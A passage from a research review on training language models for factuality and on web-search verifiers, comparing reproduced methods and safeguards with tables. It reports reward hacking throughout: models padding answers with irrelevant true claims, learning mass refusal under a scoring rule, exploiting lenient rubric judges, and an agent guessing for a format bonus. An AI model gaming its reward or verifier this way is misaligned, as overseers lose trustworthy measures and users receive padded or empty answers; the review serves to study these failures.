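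*Learning to Reason for Factuality* acknowledges that it had no human validation and that the model might have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. To reduce that risk, the team used one language model to judge claims during training and another for the final evaluation. But both set-ups got their evidence from Google, so changing the judge wouldn't reveal whether the model had learned to make claims that weak pages support.

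### An independent test of five methods

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual. They first repeated each method as closely as they could in its original set-up, but none reproduced in full. They then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the results on two sets of long answers and two of short ones. The table shows the VeriScore results for biographies. FactGRPO is their name for the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

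| Method | Supported claims per biography | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% |

Overall, no method was significantly better than the untrained model. The only two statistically significant gains were for biographies, after the researchers had filtered out irrelevant claims. FAITH had higher precision, but only because its answers had shrunk to about one word. FactGRPO's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.017, a small fraction of the published improvement.

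The FactGRPO result is weaker evidence than it looks because Amatya and colleagues trained it for only 400 steps, about 11% of the original amount, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The reward hardly moved, so their reproduction doesn't show what the full training would have done. Chen and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B also suggests that a VeriScore reward can substantially raise measured precision.

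KnowRL shows how a score can mislead. Its reward for short questions includes 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right can expect 3*p* − 1 points from answering, so declining scores higher on average whenever *p* is below two thirds. Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL's full training method avoided mass refusals during training, but four runs that departed from it ended with the model declining at least 96% of questions. The published model's accuracy on one test rose from 2.0% to 5.7% by a measure that ignores refusals, but its number of correct answers out of 500 questions fell from nine to two.

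In the reproduction, FactGRPO's reward also rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer. When the researchers asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, a model trained without the relevance term replied that it had no information about him, then added that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Including the relevance term would have made little difference, because it is worth at most 0.1. An answer that said only that the model had no information would contain no claims, so its precision term would be zero.

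Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, and 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such claims, but their figures don't show that training made these claims more common. Filtering out irrelevant claims removed about 1.4 of the untrained model's 12.0 supported claims per biography and 1.1 of FactGRPO's 10.1. The experiment shows that padding raises the reward, but the clearest evidence that training can increase padding is the falling win rate in the original study.

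The source of evidence mattered more than the method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that gave long answers. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. The rest presumably included true details that the article left out, and may also have included false claims that matched a weak source, but the comparison can't separate the two.

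### What the human audit covers

The same study includes the audit in which VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. For ordinary claims, this suggests that the verifier is too strict. VeriScore accepted about 35% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. If the audit's rates apply to them, the evidence really supported

0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 57%

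of the claims. By the same calculation, VeriScore accepted about 60% of the claims that its evidence supported and 2% of those that it didn't. This is only a rough estimate, because the rates come from the 203 claims on which both annotators agreed, and harder claims probably have higher error rates.

These figures are close to those for topic A in the example, where the verifier accepted 50% of true claims and 5% of false ones. At the start of training, when nearly all the claims were about research, 95% of accepted claims were true. An audit at that point would have produced results similar to the real one's, without revealing the problem with awards. So despite the 97%, the verifier could still be accepting some group of claims far too easily, if those claims are rare in ordinary answers.

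The audit included text from trained models, with 50 claims from each of the five methods and 50 from the untrained model. But only FactGRPO used VeriScore's own verdicts as its reward, and its short training run had barely raised that reward, so the audit contains almost no text optimised against this verifier. A new audit would need claims from a model whose reward had risen a lot. It would also need annotators to look beyond the search results, because the annotators in this audit judged only whether those results supported each claim.

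### Evidence by analogy from other verifiers

The following experiments with other kinds of verifier show what longer training can do. None involved web search, so they are evidence about web-based verifiers only by analogy.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions. A rubric listed what a good answer to each question should contain, and a language model, the verifier, decided which criteria the answer met. Three stronger models checked the verifier's decisions. The researchers counted how often all three rejected a criterion that the verifier had newly credited since the last checkpoint.

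With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the stronger models on about 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. These agreement rates cover all criteria, so they aren't directly comparable with the rejected shares, but they were a poor guide to how bad the new credits would be. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%.

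The mistakes resemble those of a verifier that matches snippets. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general topic match. These proportions barely changed during training, so the model produced more of the same kinds of errors rather than new ones.

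Even with a stronger verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including information, as a count of supported claims does.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task where a program could calculate the true quality of every answer. A model had to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that decided it. One flawed verifier checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, but not whether all of them were needed. The model learned to list too many features, for example eight when only three mattered. The flawed verifier's score ended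 at 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

Random verifier errors only slowed learning. A verifier that checked just the final decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned almost nothing from it. The harmful verifiers were those that overrated something the model could easily do more of. The harm recurred in all ten replication runs, but its size varied and it was clearly larger than chance in only seven. The models were also small, and the task was narrow.

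Researchers disagree about how noisy rewards affect training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts studies in which training tolerated verifier noise of up to 20% with others in which it amplified reward hacking. Its own experiments suggest that hacking grows when the same wrong answer works across many prompts, which may help explain the disagreement. A web-based verifier is likely to make this kind of repeated mistake. If promotional pages lead it to accept claims about awards too easily, it will do so for many people, and a model can learn the pattern.

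### Has a model learned to exploit weak web pages?

No published training run appears to have tested whether a model learns to make false claims because weak web pages support them. The conclusion that it could is an inference from separate pieces of evidence. Earlier experiments show that verifiers and search agents accept claims from weak sources, the reward formulas give credit for accepted claims whether or not they are true, and studies of other verifiers show that models can learn to exploit systematic leniency during training.

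The closest evidence concerns citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve open models on 900 questions. Some had only been trained to predict text, while others had also been trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Asking for citations raised the rate of made-up references by 47.8 percentage points more in the models with the further training. A separate scoring model, which looked only at surface features of citations and not at whether the cited works existed, scored those models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

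One would expect this if training had rewarded the appearance of evidence, but Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that simply follows instructions would also produce more citations when asked. A prediction that fabrication would increase most where it was most tempting also failed. The study didn't test reward hacking directly by changing the reward during training. It also concerns references that don't exist, whereas a verifier can find a weak web page.

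Search agents have exploited flawed rewards in other ways. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions from the open web, with a language model judging its answers. The agent initially received a bonus for correctly formatted answers, but the developers removed it after the agent learned to collect it by guessing without using its tools.

The inferred failure may not be common today. Developers often train search agents on questions with known answers, as *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes. An agent that believes a weak page and gives the wrong answer then loses the reward, so training should teach it to avoid such pages. The problem arises only when the reward depends on what the verifier finds, as it does for long answers with no answer key. A model that writes from memory, like those in the factuality experiments, never sees the pages that the verifier reads, so it could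 learn only broad patterns, for example that claims about awards tend to pass.

A model with its own search tool could satisfy the verifier much more easily. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* proposes extending its reward to such models. The model and the verifier might then find the same unsigned profile of Orvik, and a claim copied from it would probably pass. The model could raise its reward by repeating whatever its search returned, without inventing anything or learning where the verifier is weak. The reward would favor the list of laureates only if the verifier found that list too.

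## Which safeguards reduce false support, and what do they cost?

Safeguards that make a verifier accept fewer false claims usually make it accept fewer true ones too. FIRE, the verifier that stops searching once it is confident, accepted about 396 of the 472 true claims and 41 of the 159 false claims in its benchmark. If a safeguard blocked half of the false acceptances and a tenth of the true ones, it would prevent about 21 cases of false support and cause about 40 new false rejections. The share of accepted claims that are true would rise from 91% to 95%. That share rises whenever a safeguard blocks a larger fraction of the false acceptances than of the true ones. But where true claims are much more common, a good safeguard can still block more true claims than false ones.

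Published results often cover only one side of this trade-off. Experiments with misleading documents tend to leave out honest documents, and benchmark accuracy combines both kinds of error in one figure.

### Source ratings and background checks

A source rating gives the judge a score or label for a publisher. A background check is a short text about who owns and funds the publisher, what biases it is known for and whether it has failed earlier fact-checks. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) collected 6,709 of these texts from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website, and tested whether language models could write new ones. The best system ran seven fixed searches on each publisher, extracted answers from the results and incorporated them into a text one at a time.

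Its checks contained only 26.1% of the facts in the human-written ones, compared with 22.7% when the model wrote from memory. Both figures are probably a little low, because the scoring method gave the human-written checks only 84.1% when it compared them with themselves.

The checks were still useful. Schlichtkrull had GPT-4 answer contentious questions from a single web page, with and without a generated background check, and asked 11 researchers to compare the answers. The researchers preferred the answer written with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the answer written without it in 26. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how misleading the answers were, they rated those written with the check 1.57 and those written without it 2.58. These results reflect readers' opinions rather than accuracy. Ge and colleagues did measure accuracy, and found that descriptions of the sources' records improved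 it by only 0.8 to 2.3 points.

A later experiment found a much larger effect. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, gave 19 models 60 fictional scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, such as one from a fake charity. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in its summary for the user. Without help, the models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents.

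| Information given with the document | Misleading documents passed on (average of 19 models) |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| A sentence refuting it | 39% |
| A warning about its source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

The warning worked better than the refutation in every model. But all 60 documents were misleading, and Schlichtkrull had prepared an accurate warning for each, so a model that rejected every document with a warning attached would have scored perfectly. The main results include no honest documents, so they don't show how many true claims a model would reject because of a mistaken or overly harsh warning. A real verifier would also have to find out that a source was bad, and the generated background checks missed most of the known facts about the documents' publishers.

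Many sources have no rating. Media Bias/Fact Check covered 29 of the 40 sources in the 2024 experiment, and nine of its reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information. The sources came from the first page of Google results on well-known controversies, so coverage of websites about chemists is presumably much worse. A verifier that distrusts every unrated source would reject the unsigned profile of Orvik, but it would also reject an amateur historian's page with a photograph of the award ceremony.

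Schlichtkrull acknowledges that generated checks also come from web pages of uncertain reliability. Checking those pages would require another round of checks, and so on, so the process can only end with sources that the user already trusts.

### Restricted evidence stores

A stricter option is to search only a chosen collection, which keeps out most weak sources. Wikipedia is the usual choice, and its main drawback is missing information. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, it supported only about two fifths of the claims that web results had supported.

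*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tested the same 293 claims against small and full collections of evidence. The claims were 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a sequel with deliberately difficult claims) and 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset based on the work of professional fact-checkers. The small collections contained only evidence that human annotators had selected. The full collections contained 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents. Qwen 3.5, an open model with nine billion parameters, judged each claim from at most eight passages.

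The researchers also tried three more elaborate search methods on the full collections. In the first, the model searched again if the evidence seemed insufficient. In the second, it wrote a list of questions and searched for each. In the third, an agent chose its own searches and decided which passages to read.

| Store and search method | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
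| Small store, one search | about 1 | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
| Full collection, one search | about 1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Full collection, repeat search if needed | 2.3–2.7 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Full collection, list of questions | about 4.6 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Full collection, agent | 7.7–10.9 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

With one search, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the other methods recovered more than a small part of that. Most differences between the last four rows may be due to chance, because rerunning the single search changed its accuracy by two to five points. In a more stable rerun, searching again when needed raised accuracy by one to four points. On 714 additional Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54.2% of the time and the single search 55.7%. The extra searches mostly didn't help this model, though a stronger one might make better use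 of them.

The Wikipedia results suggest that a small store also makes the judge less likely to treat merely related text as decisive. With either store, the single search got 101 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that annotators had labelled "supported" or "refuted" right. The whole loss in accuracy with the full Wikipedia came from the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", where the number of correct verdicts fell from 49 with the small store to 14. Nearly all the errors on these claims were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The small store had nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, so the judge could easily abstain. The full Wikipedia nearly always had related text, and the judge often treated it as decisive. The researchers didn't check whether the evidence justified any of these verdicts, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable.

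AVeriTeC's archive was large, but it held all of the annotators' cited pages for only 39 of 99 claims. The search delivered all of those pages to the judge for only six claims.

A model can also learn to restrict its searches. In *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use search operators, which can limit a search to one website or a range of dates. During training, the model got a small reward for using an operator even if its answer was worthless. The share of queries with an operator rose from under 10% to over 75%.

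The answers improved much less. On six sets of ordinary questions, the model was right 0.4 to 1.5 points more often than DeepResearcher, a search agent built on the same base model. With at most 512 questions per set, gaps that small could be due to chance. None of the six sets tests resistance to planted or AI-written pages.

Two details suggest that this training might not help much with Orvik. In one example, the model searched only Wikipedia, found nothing and repeated the search without the restriction. That is sensible for an ordinary question, but in Orvik's case it would allow the unsigned profile to appear in the results again. The operators also include quotation marks, which find exact phrases, and using them around the claim's own words would make the query echo worse.

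### Excluding pages newer than the claim

A page published before a claim first appeared can't have copied it, so limiting search results to earlier pages blocks one route to circular verification. The limit also excludes later fact-checks.

Researchers mostly use date limits to keep leaked evidence out of their benchmark results. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, tested a fact-checking agent on the open web using only pages older than each claim. They could include just 199 of 300 claims, because the others had no explicit release date. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, applied the same limit and also discarded any page whose date their system couldn't determine. Both teams applied the limit to every system that used their search tools, so their results don't show how much false support it prevents.

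A date limit suits a rumour with a known starting date but is much less useful for a chatbot's claim. If a chatbot credits Orvik with the prize today, nearly every page on the web is older than that answer, including the profile that someone pasted from an earlier chatbot answer. The limit would have to be set before the error first appeared, which may have been in another user's conversation that the verifier has no record of.

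A verifier could instead exclude everything published since chatbots became popular in late 2022. That would remove most AI-written pages, but it would also make the verifier useless for recent facts, such as who runs PayPal now. Even a modest limit can remove good evidence. In the Casio case, the report that allowed Wikipedia's editors to correct the watch's release year appeared ten years after the error. A prize committee may well publish its list of laureates without a date, and OpenFC's rule would then discard the one page that refutes the Orvik claim.

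### Tracing pages to a common origin

A verifier could look for signs that pages depend on each other, such as shared phrases, credits and links to an earlier version, then count each group of copies as one source. Schlichtkrull notes that Dong and colleagues found in 2009 that copying makes majority votes among websites unreliable.

The earlier example with three pages about Orvik shows what tracing could achieve. The claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and each page that seems independent multiplies the odds by 4.

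| Origin of the three pages | Probability if every page counts | Probability if copies count once | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who learned of the prize separately | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| One independent author and two copies | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| The chatbot's own output | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Models similar to the chatbot | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Tracing gives the right result when two pages copied an independent author. When all three pages repeat the chatbot, tracing removes the duplicates but still treats the remaining page as evidence. When similar models made the same mistake separately, tracing doesn't help because there is no copying to find.

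Comparing each page with the chatbot's answer might expose the third case, but a close match could mean either that the page copied the chatbot or that the chatbot learned the fact from the page.

Tracing can also lead the verifier to reject true claims. Reporters who independently checked the prize committee's records might describe the award in the same standard phrase. If the verifier wrongly counts three such pages as one, its estimate falls from 0.88 to 0.31, and it will probably reject the claim.

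In Yu and colleagues' simulated web, one false search result was enough for their model to accept most of the claims. This suggests that merging copies would have prevented only a small part of the false support unless the verifier also refused to rely on a single source.

Chen, He and Li gave their agent written guidance on judging whether sources are independent. They measured only the combined effect of all the agent's guidance, so the effect of this part is unknown.

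### Answering "not enough evidence"

Abstaining is the most direct way to avoid false support. The simplest method is to have the judge state its confidence and discard any verdict below a threshold.

*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier on medical claims. The verifier searched Google and the medical database PubMed for up to five rounds, then answered "true" or "false" or abstained. It judged 97% of the claims, and its F1 score for detecting false ones was 0.497, hardly better than the 0.491 that the same model achieved without searching. Accepting only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 0.90 raised the score to 0.552 but reduced the share of claims judged to 61%.

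The improvement comes partly from the scoring, which ignores claims that the verifier left unjudged. These probably include many of the hardest claims. At least 25 of every 39 unjudged claims were true, because only 13.7% of all the test claims were false.

Iqbal and colleagues got a larger improvement by grouping related clauses instead of splitting them into atomic claims, so that a conclusion stayed with the condition or reason it depended on. In a test without web search, this raised GPT-5.4's score for detecting false claims from 0.321 to 0.431. Grouping also left fewer claims to check. But it helps only if the text contains such connections, and some weaker models did worse with automatically grouped claims.

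Other systems apply fixed rules after the judge has answered. The verifier in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* applied four such rules. A "supported" or "refuted" verdict needed at least one passage that the judge had marked as pointing that way. A "supported" verdict also needed evidence for every part of the claim. The verdict had to be "conflicting evidence" if and only if there were passages on both sides. If the claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checked whether the passages established who had said what, and when. Any verdict that broke a rule became "not enough information".

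With the small stores, the rules changed 24 of the 293 verdicts. The requirement to cover every part of the claim was never triggered.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Correct only before | Correct only after | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage must point the same way as the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Passages must establish who said what | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflicting evidence must match the verdict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

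The first rule slightly reduced accuracy, but it prevented five cases of false support while losing three correct verdicts. In those five cases, the judge had called a false claim "supported", and the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information", which is still an error but a much less harmful one. One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge reasoned that the evidence refuted this, but then entered "supported". If the rule had followed whether the judge's own passages supported or refuted each claim, instead of abstaining, all five verdicts would have been correct.

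The rule about quotations did the most harm, largely because it was triggered by a list of words. For example, the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" in Nigeria triggered it because "states" was treated as a verb of speech. On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, one fewer than if every answer had been "refuted".

Almost all of these losses came from the judge and the rules rather than from a failure of search. Of the claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, 34 ended up as "not enough information". The judge had the complete reference evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. Some of the abstentions were also due to strictness. In four cases, for example, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fake news site, which is often enough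 for professional fact-checkers to reject a claim, but the judge required evidence about the event itself.

The harm from wrongly abstaining depends on how many of the text's claims are true. In AVeriTeC, where most claims are false, the verifier abstained on 19 of the 66 refuted claims and four of the 21 supported ones. If it had reported only "supported" and "unsupported", the 19 would have counted as correct. But if the same rates applied to a text in which three quarters of the claims are true, the verifier would abstain on 14 true claims in every 100, which would be false rejections, and on seven false ones, which would be missed refutations.

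The number of correct verdicts a rule overturns also depends on the model judging the claims. The researchers gave ten models identical passages and applied every rule except the one about quotations. The rules overturned 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones. The model muse-glimmer often labeled a claim "supported" while rating the evidence as covering too little of it. The coverage rule overturned 15 of its "supported" verdicts, at least nine of which were correct. Strict rules reduce false support but increase false rejection, and the size of each effect has to be measured separately for each model. All 293 claims had been used during the system's development, so the exact figures may not carry over to new claims.

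### Agents with training or professional guidance

A verifier might avoid more errors of both kinds if it searched better. Chen, He and Li tried to improve search with guidelines published by fact-checkers at the news agency AFP. A language model turned these into ten short guides on topics such as rating sources, tracing statistics and looking for counter-evidence. Their agent, SkillCheck, chooses which guides to read at each step. The baseline was DEFAME, the same agent without the guides.

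On 491 AVeriTeC claims with a fixed collection of documents, the guides raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 points across four models. GPT-4o improved from 70.8% to 74.8%. On the open web, with the date limit, three models gained 5.6 to 7.0 points. Giving the agent AFP's original documents instead raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, so rewriting them as guides mattered. The guides increased GPT-4o's cost per claim from about 1.1 cents to 7 cents, but the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini was more accurate with them than GPT-4o was without them.

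Two examples show how stricter evidence requirements can prevent false support but leave true claims unverified. One false claim attributed a remark about "stupid questions" to Amy Coney Barrett at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing. DEFAME accepted it because a page supported another part of the claim, that she had held up a blank notepad. SkillCheck searched for the remark itself, found no source and answered "refuted". The other claim correctly stated that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. DEFAME found estimates of 53% to 54% and accepted it. SkillCheck found the exact figure in a presidential speech but required official statistics for that year, so it answered "not enough information".

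OpenFC relies on training instead. Wang and colleagues first trained the small model Qwen3-8B to imitate 4,361 successful fact-checks by a larger search agent, after GPT-5.1 had corrected those fact-checks step by step. They then used reinforcement learning on claims that the model still got wrong at least some of the time. The reward depended mainly on whether the verdict matched a known label, not on another verifier's approval.

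With the same search tools, the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 50.6% before training, 57.7% after imitation and 70.4% after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 with its own web search scored 65.0%. The gain over the untrained model averaged 25 points on the three benchmarks that had supplied training claims and 14 points on the other three, so some of the gain was specific to the training data.

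Training for correct verdicts can also discourage abstention. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 66.2% after imitation training to 71.6%, but lowered the average F1 score across the four verdicts from 46.5 to 37.8. That average counts rare verdicts as much as common ones, so the drop suggests that the model was doing worse on some of the rare ones. The final version gave claims labelled "not enough information" 1.5 times the normal weight and added a small reward for efficient searching, reaching 75.4% accuracy and an average F1 of 52.2.

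Both agents were tested on ordinary benchmark claims, so their results don't measure how well they handle planted or AI-written pages. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from less false support. Better searching probably helps when good counter-evidence exists, as Xiao and Yu found when they told agents to look for it. In a data void, the most an agent can do is recognize that its only source is weak.

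### A copied page about Orvik

Suppose the unsigned profile copied the claim about the prize from a chatbot's answer, and a Bergen newspaper then repeated it in an article about local scientists. Both pages call Orvik "winner of the 1987 Halden Prize for chemistry". A new user then asks a verifier to check the same claim.

A source rating would probably flag the profile but not the newspaper. A date limit would exclude neither, because both are older than the user's question. A confidence threshold and a rule that some passage must support the verdict are both unlikely to help, because the passages state the claim plainly. If the verifier searched only Wikipedia, it would probably find nothing and answer "not enough evidence". If its collection included newspaper archives, it would find the error there.

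A verifier that traces sources could recognise the shared phrase and count the two pages as one source. This would change the verdict to "not enough evidence" only if the verifier also required two independent sources. It would still have to find the list of laureates to reach "refuted".

Requiring two independent sources would also make the verifier reject true claims in the rest of the biography. Orvik did move to Bergen, but perhaps only her obituary mentions it. The verifier would reject many other true details about little-known people for the same reason.

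Combining safeguards increases the loss of true claims. If three safeguards each lost a tenth of the true claims independently, together they would lose 27%. The losses would probably overlap, because most of these safeguards are most likely to reject facts that few sources report. The total would then be smaller, but it would mainly affect people like Orvik.

| Safeguard | Failure addressed | Evidence | Cost |
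|---|---|---|---|
| Source ratings and background checks | Weak sources | Accurate warnings reduced the share of misleading documents that models passed on from 88% to 15% | Loss of true claims not measured; many sources have no rating |
| Restricted evidence store | Weak, planted and AI-written pages | Indirect: judges abstained correctly more often with a small store | Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web results did |
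| Training to restrict searches | Weak sources | 0.4 to 1.5 points above a similar agent on ordinary questions | Extra training; may return to the open web when it finds nothing |
| Date limit | Pages that copied the claim after it appeared | Effect not measured separately | Loses later corrections and, in some systems, all undated pages |
| Tracing pages to a common origin | Copies that look like independent evidence | Worked example only | May merge sources that really are independent |
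| Confidence threshold | Verdicts based on thin evidence | F1 for false medical claims rose from 0.497 to 0.552 | Share of claims judged fell from 97% to 61% |
| Validation rules | Verdicts that don't match their evidence | One rule prevented five cases of false support | Together, the rules lost ten correct verdicts and gained five |
| Professional guidance | Poor queries and hasty verdicts | Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 7.0 points; not measured on planted pages | About six times the cost per claim; some true claims lost to strictness |
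| Training as a fact-checker | Poor queries and stopping too early | Average accuracy rose from 50.6% to 70.4%; not measured on planted pages | Labelled claims and expensive training; smaller gains on unfamiliar benchmarks |
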